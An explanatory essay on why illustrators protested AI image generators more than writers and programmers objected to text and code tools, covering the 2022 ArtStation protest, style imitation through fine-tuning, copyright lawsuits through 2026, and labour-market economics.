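# Why AI-generated images, text and code draw different public reactions

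## How AI images, text and code arrived and who objected

Generative AI systems produce new pictures, writing or software on request. Three kinds reached a wide public between the summer of 2021 and the end of 2022: image generators, chatbots that write prose, and code assistants, which complete or write computer programs. All three learned from work that people had put online, but the trades they affected reacted differently. Illustrators and concept artists protested together and accused the image companies of theft. Programmers mostly adopted the new tools. Writers mounted no comparable protest in the first months.

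### What the systems do

A generative model learns from a very large number of examples, called its training data, and then produces new items of the same sort. Zucconi explains in a primer on AI art that developers of image models scraped their training pictures from the web, where anyone could view them, though many were still under copyright. The user asks for a result with a prompt, usually a short description in ordinary words.

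Most image models of 2022 work by diffusion. Developers add random noise to pictures and train the model to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt. A prompt can also steer results toward particular training data. Some users added "trending on ArtStation" to their prompts, which pulled results toward the most popular pictures on ArtStation, a site where professional artists show their work, according to The Decoder's *Artists fight "Trending on Artstation" by trending on Artstation*. A text model learns to predict the next word of a passage, and it writes by predicting one word after another. A code assistant is a text model whose training data includes a lot of program code.

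The user's experience varies more than the underlying technology does. Someone who asks for a picture gets a finished image in seconds, often one they could not have made, and can see at a glance whether they like it. Changing a detail by hand takes skill they may lack, so they tend to ask the AI again. Someone who asks for a paragraph can normally write one too, and can cut or reword the result, but good prose can hide bad content. *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, by the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne, describes ChatGPT writing impressive prose in the style of the King James Bible that advised pushing a knife into a video recorder to remove a peanut-butter sandwich.

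Early code assistants put suggestions into the file a programmer was writing, where the programmer could run the code to test them and discard any that weren't useful. So people who used code assistants were usually programmers themselves, unlike users of image generators, who often weren't artists.

Economists speak of automation when a machine does a task in place of a worker, and of augmentation when it helps a worker who still does the task. Whether an image generator automates or augments depends a good deal on who is using it. O'brien (2023), in *AiArt*, an opinion piece for a professional society of computer engineers, counts image generators as automation because they deliver a tree rather than help an artist shade one, unlike call-centre software, which gives staff useful information. But Zucconi describes functions that repaint one part of a picture or extend it past its edges,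 which save artists hours of retouching.

### From Copilot to ChatGPT

GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share their code, opened a limited preview of its assistant Copilot on 29 June 2021. GitHub (2021) called it a "pair programmer", after the practice of two people coding side by side, and disclosed that its training data included public source code. Press coverage was friendly, and The Next Web's *GitHub introduces an AI pal to help you code better* (2021) presented Copilot as a form of autocompletion.

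The image generators followed in 2022. The dates below for images and text come from *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023), which mostly dates tools from the start of public testing, so other chronologies can differ by some months.

| Date | System | What it makes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 June 2021 | GitHub Copilot | Code |
| 21 March 2022 | Midjourney | Images |
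| 20 July 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Images |
| 22 August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Images |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Text, including code |

As of late 2026, image models produce polished pictures in almost any style, and text models write long documents and hold extended conversations. Code assistants have changed the most. In March, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes DALL-E and ChatGPT, said AI had gone within months from giving simple coding help to carrying out complex tasks.

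### The protest on ArtStation

ArtStation is a portfolio site for people who make art for games, films and other entertainment. Art directors use its front page to find people to hire, as an art lead on the game *SMITE* pointed out in comments that 80 Level published. AI images began to appear on that page in early December 2022.

On Tuesday 13 December, ArtStation users started posting the same picture to their portfolios, a red "no" sign over the letters "AI". Vice's *Artists Are Revolting Against AI Art on ArtStation* traced the protest to the illustrator Nicholas Kole. He had seen a costume designer, Imogen Chayes, post the picture, which another illustrator, Alexander Nanitchkov, had drawn. Her post was sliding down the page while an AI image did well, so Kole reposted the picture to keep it visible and invited his Twitter followers to join in.

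PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022) put the turnout at thousands of users, while The Decoder reported hundreds of artists over two days. The picture dominated the site's trending page.

The protesters had two complaints, which they often made together. One was that showing AI images beside their own work demeaned the skill and time that went into it. The other was that generative models steal from the people whose work they learned from, whether or not a court would agree. Kole described the output as the product of "data mined from the labor of real humans". Some protesters wanted ArtStation to ban AI images, while others wanted it at least to make labels compulsory.

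ArtStation did neither, replying on the Wednesday that its rules allowed AI in making a work and that it did not want to become a "gatekeeper" holding back AI research. Its owner, Epic Games, told Vice that it had no agreement letting AI companies scrape the site. Moderators removed protest images and users posted new ones, some with the words "Round Two", according to Artnet News' *Independent Artists Are Fighting Back Against A.I. Image Generators With Innovative Online Protests*. By 16 December the site had added a "NoAI" tag that let artists refuse the use of their work in AI systems. The tag satisfied few of them, because they had to apply it to one work at a time and anything without it stayed available by default. DeviantArt, an older art site, went through a similar quarrel.

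Artists kept organising after the episode. When the auction house Christie's later planned a sale entirely of AI art, they signed an open letter accusing AI companies of "mass theft", Smithsonian Magazine reported. Some of the artists who signed were already suing such companies over training.

### The forecast that put creative work last

A decade earlier, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) had rated artists among the workers least at risk from automation. It estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 American occupations within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. A statistical model then extended the labels to the rest, using nine scores per occupation for abilities such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The estimated probability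 was 4.2% for fine artists, a group that includes illustrators, and 3.8% for writers and authors. Frey and Osborne concluded that occupations needing a high degree of creative intelligence were unlikely to be automated "in the next decades".

They argued that a computer can easily produce something new, but that it is hard to state what people value in a picture or a joke clearly enough to put it into a program. They thought programming was less safe from automation, since large databases of programs might one day let algorithms learn to write software. They estimated the chance of automation at 4.2% for application developers and 48% for computer programmers, who in the American job classification mainly turn other people's specifications into code.

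Many people expected creative work to be hard to automate. In *Creativity vs. Robots*, Bakhshi, Frey and Osborne (2015) estimated that 86% of American workers in highly creative jobs were at low or no risk of automation. Their creative group included IT specialists as well as artists. Sam Altman said in 2014 that computers were "nowhere near" being any good in cases that required creativity. In October 2023, he conceded that creativity had proved easier for AI than people had thought (Jones, 2023, *How Sam Altman got it wrong on a key part of AI*).

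The systems of 2022 avoided the obstacle that the 2013 forecast had identified. Nobody had to write down what makes a good picture, because the models learned the regularities from millions of existing ones. In 2023, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had "firmly believed" creative tasks would remain a safe haven, and concluded that they had partly underestimated how much machines would soon do. They still thought creative jobs less prone to automation than most, but according to the Oxford Internet Institute they now expected that easier production might bring creative professionals more competition and lower wages. The forecast concerned whole occupations, and illustrators have not vanished, but its argument that machines could not do the central task failed.

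The shock of this reversal was surely part of the artists' anger, but it does not fully explain it. Writers and application developers had received almost the same reassurance, to within half a percentage point, and they did not flood a website in December 2022 as artists did.

### Three questions that people run together

Talk of a "backlash against AI art" mixes up how the public judges finished work, how a profession judges a tool aimed at it, and how loud each group is online. These may not match. A person may enjoy an AI picture and still think its maker wronged somebody. Members of a profession may resent a tool but say little about it online, or they may be divided, with only one side posting.

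Neither the early evidence nor later polls show a simple ranking of public opinion with images at the bottom. Miyazaki and colleagues analysed about 3 million English-language tweets by about 1.1 million users, up to March 2023, and scored each tweet's tone with a language model. Tweets about image tools were clearly more positive than tweets about chat tools. The tweets are comments on the tools by people who chose to post, so they are only indirect evidence of how the public judges a finished picture or essay.

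In the same data, illustrators were the most negative of 30 occupations by a wide margin, and their complaints centred on copyright. The researchers inferred occupations from user profiles and averaged each person's tweets before averaging the group, so that a few prolific posters could not determine the result. Every occupation's tweets about the category that contained code tools were more positive than its usual tweets. This is limited evidence of attitudes to Copilot, because the category also held general text models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Copilot accounted for under a fifth of its tweets.

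Writers were also among the comparatively negative occupations, though far less so than illustrators. Their lack of organised protest early on therefore does not seem to mean they were content. ChatGPT was less than four months old when the data ended, so writers had had little time to organise.

Illustrators are also among the more negative professions in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes that reports cautious optimism about generative AI overall. The review lists lawyers as more negative too, but Miyazaki and colleagues found them unusually positive, so how other professions compare seems to depend on the study. Attitudes within a profession also change. The Chinese painters in *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) turned sharply against AI pictures in 2022, calling them shallow and soulless, and their views of AI-assisted painting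 had shifted markedly again by 2024.

A trending page is a poor guide to how many people objected. ArtStation claimed more than 3 million users in 2022, so even several thousand protesters would have been less than one per cent of its accounts. The other users did not necessarily disagree with the protest, since most people on any site post nothing.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a longer record from Reddit, a site of user-run discussion boards. The researchers collected 931,640 posts from November 2022 to June 2026, some from 21 boards devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI and the rest from four large general boards about it. They labelled a post toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. On the devoted boards 30.0% of posts were toxic, against 4.4% on the general ones. After the researchers removed deleted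 and very short posts, the devoted boards held about 19% of the rest, and at those rates they account for roughly 62% of the toxic posts. The researchers chose the boards, so these shares describe their sample and not Reddit as a whole. Abuse came from both sides, and on the pro-AI boards 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI.

Much of this dispute is about images. Five of the 21 devoted boards have "art" or "artist" in their names, and they supply 37% of the posts on all 21. None is named for writing or programming, though names are a crude guide, and programmers may well argue about AI on ordinary programming boards. Art boards also have rules that sort their members, so a visitor to any one of them will find nearly unanimous opinion. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) documents that some ban AI images outright, one accepts only AI images, and another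 forbids members to question whether a picture came from an AI tool.

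## The view that artists object to copying without consent

The ArtStation protesters said they were angry because companies had copied their pictures without asking and built a product that competed with them. Companies also copied from writers and programmers, so this complaint explains why illustrators reacted more strongly only if the copying was somehow different for them. People may recognize the source of a picture more easily than the source of a paragraph. It may also matter that many programmers had already agreed to let others reuse their work.

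Several thousand people repeated the charge in February 2025 by signing an open letter asking Christie's to cancel its AI sale. They argued that many of the works came from models trained on copyrighted art without a licence, and that the companies behind those models were competing with the artists they had copied. Christie's went ahead with the sale, replying that in most cases the artists had trained their tools on their own material. If so, the letter's main objection didn't apply to those artists' works.

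### How a model learns to imitate one artist

The easiest way to imitate an artist with an image model is to put the artist's name in the prompt. Developers train the model on pictures paired with the text that appeared with them on the web, and for a well-known artist that text often includes the name. The model learns from many such pairs which colours, shapes and textures tend to go with the name, so typing it steers the picture toward those features. The user needs no drawing skill and never handles the artist's files.

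Without further training, an image model can imitate only artists who appear often in its training data. Baio (2022), in *Invasive Diffusion*, found that Stable Diffusion drew a good Mickey Mouse but struggled with Garfield and could not produce Baio's own likeness at all. Most working illustrators also appear too rarely to be imitated, but further training, usually called fine-tuning, can add them.

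On 26 August 2022 Google researchers announced DreamBooth, a technique that teaches an existing image model a new person, object or style from as few as three to five pictures. They kept the code private, saying people might use it to mislead viewers. Eleven days later an engineer at Amazon's cloud company released a public version for Stable Diffusion.

That autumn Ogbogu Kalu, a mechanical engineering student in Canada, used DreamBooth to imitate Hollie Mengert, a Los Angeles illustrator and character designer. Kalu wanted to make comic books and could not get a consistent drawn style out of Stable Diffusion. He had not known Mengert's work until he tried to help another Reddit user who was getting poor results with it. The process went roughly like this:

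1. Kalu put together a better set of pictures, 32 of Mengert's illustrations.
2. He linked them to a phrase, "holliemengert artstyle", that would call up the style in a prompt.
3. The software trained the model further on the 32 pictures, by the same adding and removing of noise. The model could already draw trees and faces from its original training, so it only had to learn how Mengert's differed. This took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics processor and cost less than $2.
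4. Kalu posted the adjusted model on the web under an open licence. Anyone could then ask for "illustration of a princess in the forest, holliemengert artstyle".

Baio repeated the exercise with 30 photographs of Baio's own face. It took 20 minutes and cost about 40 cents.

Mengert learned about the model from friends and fans. She told Baio that it felt invasive to find her name on a tool nobody had asked her about, and that she would have refused permission. She could not have given permission for some of the pictures anyway, because she had drawn them for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, who own them.

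She did not think the imitation was good. The model reproduced brush textures and some colours and shapes, which she called the most superficial part of art, but missed the expressions and characters that she believes get her hired. This made the use of her name worse, because people would connect her with pictures she would not have drawn.

Kalu replied that training was legal, that a court would probably find it fair, and that nobody can copyright a style. He also argued that the model contained no pictures, since its makers had reduced more than 100 terabytes of images to a file of about 4 gigabytes. A file that size can't store the whole collection, though the model could still have memorised particular images. When Baio told him how Mengert felt, Kalu renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a note that she had no part in it. Two days later he released another model, trained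 on 40 images by the comic artist James Daly III.

It is one case, and both people were unusually willing to talk, but it shows that the injury could be as specific as an illustrator finding her own name used as a command on a web page. In the most popular comment under Kalu's announcement, on a board for users of Stable Diffusion, someone asked how the artist must feel now that thousands of people could copy her style. Whether the wider public minds unlicensed training, and whether viewers think less of a picture when they know about it, are separate questions for polls and experiments.

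### Why a picture gives away its source

A novelist in Mengert's position might never have noticed the copying. Alberto Romero used this difference to explain the two groups' reactions in *Why Generative AI Angers Artists but Not Writers*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge in early 2023. Romero, a writer, saw fellow writers using the new tools, dismissing them or ignoring them, while artists were furious. Both groups seemed equally exposed, so Romero looked for the reason in how people perceive pictures and prose.

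On this account, style is central to visual art, and viewers see it at a glance. One person Romero quotes points out that a cubist influence is easy to spot, whereas it takes a trained reader to recognise a sentence as Hemingway's. Another, the Wired journalist Will Knight, observed that copying and remixing are much harder to sense in text than in images. So a person who looks at an AI picture may feel that it draws on an artist's work, and may even know whose. A chatbot's paragraph draws just as much on earlier writers, but few readers could name them.

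Romero also noticed that image models did not copy artists very accurately, and quoted Mengert to show it. Artists often mocked the results, but Romero thought they feared that most viewers would not see the flaws or would not care. Readers are less forgiving, because they notice a misspelt word or an invented fact at once. People therefore accept an AI picture as good enough sooner than they accept an AI essay, which puts illustrators in more danger than writers.

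The point about errors is out of date. It described the ChatGPT of early 2023, and text models now write long documents that most readers would not fault for grammar or coherence. It also concerns competition more than copying, since a picture can be good enough to replace an artist's work without resembling that artist's style. Romero presented the essay as exploration and had no measurements. Writers were also less calm than they seemed. In the tweets that Miyazaki and colleagues analysed, they were among the more negative occupations, though far less negative than illustrators.

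The point about style is stronger, and it fits that ordering. Illustrators and writers could both object to the training, but illustrators could see the results in other people's feeds every day. However, a user can ask a chatbot for a story in a living novelist's style as easily as Kalu's users could ask for a princess in Mengert's, and in both cases the user knows whose style it is. The difference arises when the result circulates without its prompt, because strangers recognise the illustrator being imitated more readily than the novelist.

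Visible resemblance is also different from provable copying. Kalu's outputs looked somewhat like Mengert's work, but neither Mengert nor Baio claimed that they reproduced any one of her illustrations. Some programmers sued over Copilot with examples of it producing "essentially verbatim" copies of their code. The law usually treats verbatim copying as much more serious than resemblance, yet the Copilot copies upset far fewer people. If the theft claim explains the artists' anger, they are objecting to something closer to taking an identity than to duplicating a work.

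### The rules programmers already had

Programmers had settled much of the question of reuse before code assistants existed. The makers of open-source software publish its source code, usually under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it on certain conditions. Attribution is one of the most common conditions, according to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026). Anyone who copies the code must include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Some licences also require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it on the same terms.

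Programmers who publish code under an open-source licence say in writing that strangers may copy it. Illustrators who post a portfolio expect strangers to look at it and perhaps hire them, but they have not given that permission. Companies took both kinds of work from public websites to use as training data.

Programmers' daily practice matters at least as much as licences. *The AI art discourse and programming*, on kronis.dev, describes a job that consists largely of joining together code that other people wrote, from the kernel of the operating system to the libraries that format dates and take payments. Programmers also copy answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The article treats a code assistant that suggests a known solution as a faster way of doing what programmers already did. Both the assistant and Stack Overflow can be wrong, and programmers have to understand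 the code from either before using it.

The same post was a response to a dispute over a shirt with an AI-made design, sold by the makers of the video game *Terraria*. After fans complained, the company withdrew the shirt and refunded every buyer, and its merchandise partner rewrote its contracts to forbid AI in product design. The programmer was puzzled at first, since the company had approved the design when it thought a person had drawn it. After thinking it over, the programmer granted that artists had a real grievance, because companies took their work without permission and used it to compete with them. This is one person's view, but it shows how copying without permission can seem like theft to people in one trade even if it is ordinary reuse in another.

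The consent view does not easily explain the contract ban, however. The ban covers any use of AI, including tools trained entirely on licensed pictures, so the fans and the company were not applying a rule about training data, or at least not only that.

Some programmers did think that the AI companies had broken the rules. Five of them sued anonymously, objecting that Copilot sometimes returned their code without the names, notices and licence terms they had attached to it. They had allowed copying on the condition that this information was kept, so restoring it could satisfy them, at least in principle. Mengert objected that she had never allowed any copying. A credit line would have made things worse for her, because she wanted her name off the tool.

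### What the courts had decided by December 2026

The lawsuits roughly show how seriously each trade took copying without consent, and how far judges agree that it's theft. The dates for the artists' class action come from PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), those for the authors' settlement from AP (2026), and the latest stage of the British case from Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

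| Work | Case | Begun | Decided so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Doe v. GitHub (US) | November 2022 | Appeals court rejected the claim over dropped credit, 16 September 2026 | Two claims for breach of contract |
| Images | Andersen v. Stability AI (US) | January 2023 | Nothing on whether training was lawful | Hearing on 29 September 2027; no trial date |
| Images | Getty Images v. Stability AI (UK) | January 2023 | High Court rejected the copyright claim, November 2025 | Getty's appeal, which it argued in November 2026 |
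| Books | Bartz v. Anthropic (US) | 2024 | Training lawful but pirated copies not, summer 2025; $1.5 billion settlement approved 20 July 2026 | Payment of authors and publishers |

Most of the American cases depend on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Courts ask, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original.

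Andersen is the case closest to the ArtStation protest. Artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway on behalf of everyone in the same position, in the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. Judge William Orrick has extended the timetable twice in 2026, and PayAuthors reports that he does not expect to do so again. At the 2027 hearing he will consider whether the artists may sue as a class and whether he can decide any of the claims without a trial. The copyright claims continue against all four companies, and Midjourney also faces a claim under the Lanham Act, the American statute on trademarks and false endorsement. Nearly four years after the protest, no American court has ruled on whether the companies wronged these artists.

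Getty Images, which licenses photographs, lost its copyright claims over Stable Diffusion at the High Court in London, partly because the model was trained outside Britain. The court also held that the model was not itself an infringing copy, as it did not store the pictures. A court in Munich has since taken the opposite view of a music model, in a case about six compositions and a company called Suno. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union magazine The Freelance, reports the judges' reasoning that a model copies a song if users can get the song back out of it, much as an MP3 file copies a recording despite discarding some of the data. The ruling doesn't settle what happens to a picture that a model never reproduces, which is the usual situation for a working illustrator.

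Companies with valuable characters have also sued. In August 2026, Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal were fighting Midjourney's attempt to narrow their case, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. Studios are better placed than Mengert because copyright can protect a character such as Mickey Mouse but not a way of drawing.

The programmers' case has gone further than the artists' but on a narrower question. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law of 1998, forbids removing the author's name or copyright notice from a protected work. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the programmers could sue because they faced a substantial risk of injury. But it held that Copilot does not remove these notices, because it writes new code that never contained them, and the law covers only their removal from an existing copy. The judges declined to consider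 a second theory, about the training data going into the model, because the programmers had raised it too late. The current complaint does not claim that training infringed copyright, so this case will probably not answer the question that artists care about most.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that speaks for programmers, opposed the programmers' claim and filed a brief against it. Its article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim* (Mullin, 2026) called the ruling a big win for internet users and programmers. A 3D artist has tried the same legal theory without success so far. In August 2026 a judge dismissed the artist's suit, which alleged that Meta had removed copyright information from art used for training, but allowed the artist to amend it (Law360, *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*).

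Authors have won the most money. The thriller novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup ruled that training on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case and says the judge who approved it rejected arguments that it was too small. Anthropic paid over how it got the books, and because the case was settled, no higher court will review Alsup's ruling on training in it.

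Other judges may yet disagree with him. A judge in California also ruled for Meta on training, and the 13 bestselling authors who lost asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, citing conflicting decisions elsewhere (Law360, *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). In September a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that copying protected material to build training data was not fair use (Music Business Worldwide, *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training*, 2026). The defendant was a defunct legal research startup that had copied from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The judges noted that the case did not involve generative AI (Law360, *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). The large consolidated case against OpenAI in New York had reached the same question by October 2026, but these reports include no ruling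 in it.

### People learn by looking too

Defenders of image models respond to the theft claim by arguing that every illustrator learned by studying other people's pictures, often by copying them, and nobody calls that stealing. The law seems to support them, since it protects particular works but not style. Image companies still rely on this distinction. In October 2026, Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a suit over about 104,000 car photographs, arguing among other things that the outputs copied only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026)).

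Some artists reject the comparison outright. O'brien likens the models to a person who traces the *Mona Lisa* and claims the result as their own, and describes them as splicing existing pieces together. This is wrong as a general account of diffusion models, and Kalu was right that their pictures are not collages. The better replies accept this and object to the comparison on other grounds.

A reader who commented under Baio's article argued that people can't help absorbing what they see, because they need their eyes to get through the day. A developer, by contrast, chooses which files to load, and could have chosen others or asked first. Whatever the finished model contains, the developer depends on the artists' property, because the model could not exist without those files. Another reader objected that information passes from one artist's canvas to another's in much the same way, which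 may be true but doesn't answer the point about choice. Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues in its brief against OpenAI that a market in licences for AI training already exists, so companies that copy without paying measurably harm it.

The speed and scale of copying also matter. Mengert had been a working artist since 2011. A student would need a long time to learn to draw like her, would probably develop their own style along the way, and could then make only so many pictures. Kalu needed an evening, and afterwards anyone with the file could make as many pictures as they liked. The customs that tolerate imitation developed when people could only imitate slowly, so it seems reasonable for artists to say that they never agreed to this version of it.

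Artists also object to the competition. They usually accept that a pupil may one day take work from a teacher, but a model trained on an illustrator's pictures competes with that illustrator immediately and at almost no cost. When asked whether artists should have any say, Kalu conceded that the case was different because "it directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them". O'brien adds that if anyone can feed a distinctive style to a generator, artists have less reason to spend years developing one.

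These replies answer the argument from learning fairly well, and they do not depend on the law. O'Brien makes this last point with a comparison meant for people who work in software. If a team finished a program and a rival sold a near-copy at half the price, changed just enough to be safe from a lawsuit, the team would be frustrated precisely because the rival had broken no rule. Artists who are told that anyone may copy a style feel something similar, and a ruling against them in 2027 would be unlikely to change their minds.

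### Companies copied text and code as well

All of these replies also apply to prose and code. Developers chose which files to load for text models and code assistants too. Those models also work at a scale no person could match, and they are sold in the markets of the people whose work they were trained on. The worst conduct that a judge has found in the cases above involved books. If copying without consent were enough to explain the anger, we would expect novelists to have protested first and programmers to have refused to use Copilot.

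The order of events also counts against this view. Programmers sued in November 2022, before the ArtStation protest and about two months before the artists sued. Two of their lawyers, Joseph Saveri and Matthew Butterick, then helped bring the artists' case. So programmers could make the same accusation, in public and with legal backing, before illustrators could. Five did so anonymously, but most of their colleagues went on adopting the tool.

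A defender of the consent view can reply that writers found out later. A chatbot's prose doesn't show which novels the chatbot was trained on, so authors needed other evidence, such as lists of the pirated collections. PayAuthors, for example, now has a page where authors can check their books. Authors sued once they had that evidence, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of the books in the Anthropic settlement. That figure is weak evidence of how angry they were, because a $3,000 payment is reason enough to file a claim. But the delay does fit Romero's idea that people react to copying they can see.

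The view is harder to defend for code. Open-source licences gave permission on certain conditions, which the lawsuit alleged Copilot ignored, and copying in breach of those conditions is also copying without consent. Licences written before code assistants existed also did not clearly cover training one. Programmers who cared mainly about consent therefore had grounds to object, and the majority who did not object must have given more weight to something else. The programmer at kronis.dev suggests it might be that the tool saved time on work the programmer was still paid to do.

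The consent view explains some features of the artists' reaction better than others. It accounts for the wording of their complaints and their particular bitterness about names in prompts. It also implies that artists would accept a model whose makers had asked and paid for every picture. Some surely would, but a licence would not change the choice facing the seller in the kronis.dev post's hypothetical example, who can buy a $5 AI design that takes minutes or commission an artist for $200.

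## The view that the reaction depends on income and control over the work

On the economic view, the lost income matters more than how the model learned to draw. A seller who takes the $5 design saves $195, and an illustrator loses a commission. People welcome a tool that helps them do their own work, as coding assistants did for programmers in 2022, but resent one that lets their customers manage without them, as image generators did that year. Copying still matters on this view, but mainly because the copies compete with the originals.

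### Who keeps the time that a tool saves

Suppose an illustrator charges $200 for a picture that takes ten hours, or $20 an hour. A tool that halves the time doubles the illustrator's hourly earnings if the price stays the same. A salaried programmer with a similar tool earns the same as before, and the employer gets the extra output. While the price holds, the illustrator has more reason to be pleased.

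The price will probably fall, because other illustrators can get the same tool and some will do the job for $100. The illustrator then earns $20 an hour again and needs twice as many commissions to fill the week. The client may also use the tool directly instead of hiring an illustrator.

A programmer's salary doesn't change each time a task gets quicker. An employer that needs less labour can dismiss people or hire fewer. In *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, Raymond and Dillon (2026) found that large firms that adopted Copilot cut hiring for junior, code-heavy jobs, while departures did not rise. Most of the people who lost out were not yet programmers at those firms, so they were badly placed to protest as members of the profession.

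American artists are more likely than software developers to be self-employed, and they earn less. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Craft and Fine Artists*, 58% of workers in that category, which includes potters and jewellers as well as illustrators, are self-employed. The careers website MyFuture gives 3% for software developers. The Bureau reports that median pay in May 2025 was $55,490 for fine artists, the narrower category that contains illustrators, and $135,980 for developers. Fine artists' pay also fell by 12.1% after inflation between 2015 and 2025, according to Adobe's *economic state of creative professions*. Adobe sells image software, but it took the pay data from official statistics. Public image generators existed for only about the last three years of that decade, so they probably don't explain the whole fall. Many illustrators had little financial security when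 the tools arrived.

### What happens when the price halves

A trade as a whole can gain or lose from a faster tool, depending on how much more people buy when the price drops. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, written here as e. If output per hour doubles and the price halves, buyers want 2^e times as much and each item takes half the labour, so the total labour needed changes by a factor of 2^(e − 1).

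Suppose a market buys 100 pictures a month and each takes ten hours to make, for a total of 1,000 hours of work. An AI tool then cuts the time per picture to five hours, and competition halves the price.

| Elasticity (e) | Pictures bought | Hours of work | Compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 707 | 71% |
| 1 | 200 | 1,000 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 283 | 1,414 | 141% |

Hourly earnings are the same in every row because each picture pays half as much and takes half as long. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, nearly three in ten illustrators have no work. If it is 1.5, there is work for about 40% more illustrators, and they all have good reason to like the tool.

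The elasticity of demand matters more when productivity gains are larger. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the economist Gans quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the remaining 10%. That would make each worker ten times as productive, so everyone would keep a job only if people wanted ten times as much of the product. With an elasticity of 0.5, the amount of work would fall to about 32% of its original level.

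Demand for software seems more elastic than demand for illustration. Most organisations can list programs they would like but can't justify paying for, and each fall in cost makes some of them worthwhile. A novel needs only one cover, however cheap covers become. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, points out that American software output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, but total output grew even faster, so the number of developers also increased. This growth in jobs may not last. Demand for cloth also grew for more than a century as machines made it cheaper, but textile employment fell once people had enough clothes.

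Bessen's figures alone do not measure the elasticity, since people also bought more software because of smartphones and rising incomes. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) leaves open whether cheaper production will expand total demand for software. The contrast with illustration is therefore an assumption, and the recent evidence does not support it very well.

In December 2022, the month of the ArtStation protest, a large stock-image marketplace announced that it would let artists sell labelled AI images, except in certain markets. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, used those markets as a comparison and estimated that the change raised total sales by 82%. Sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, so the growth did not go to people who kept drawing or photographing as before. Stock images are cheap and fairly generic, and the effect on commissioned illustration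 may be different.

For software, the evidence on demand is weaker than optimists suggest. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers and estimated that AI tools together raised their commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, while releases of finished software rose by only 30%. New apps multiplied in some of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not increase in any of them. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use, where much of the unmet demand may be.

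*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) gives two conditions for cheaper work to create jobs. Demand must respond to price, and the technology must not easily replace the human part of the work. Software and illustration seem to differ more on the second condition. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software, so extra AI output is a poor replacement for the people who review and release it. In the stock-image market, someone with a prompt could produce an item for sale with very little other labour. The calculation above assumed that each picture still took an illustrator five hours, so it overstates the work left for illustrators wherever clients or newcomers can do without them.

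### Which part of the job the machine does

Most jobs combine tasks that take years to learn with tasks that almost anyone could do. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson argue that the effect of automation on workers depends on which of these tasks a machine takes over. If it takes over the routine tasks, the job becomes harder to enter, and the people who still qualify earn more. If it takes over the expert tasks, many more people can do the remaining work, and competition among them lowers pay.

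Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two occupations that looked equally likely to disappear 40 years ago. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks and left them with the difficult reconciliations. Their wages rose by 39% while employment fell by 32%. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the pricing and tracking that had required training, which left counting and shelving. Their wages fell by 13% and employment grew by 175%. Across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, Autor and Thompson find that wages rose by 18% when the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation.

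Autor and Thompson do not discuss illustrators, but their argument applies to them easily. An image model does the expert part of the job, which is drawing well. Clients feel able to do the rest themselves, by deciding what the picture should show and choosing among the results. The stock-image marketplace changed much as one would expect from this argument. Goldberg estimates that the number of active artists rose by 47%, while the number working without AI fell by 29%. The occupation became easier to enter, which helps newcomers but hurts anyone whose income depended on it being hard to enter.

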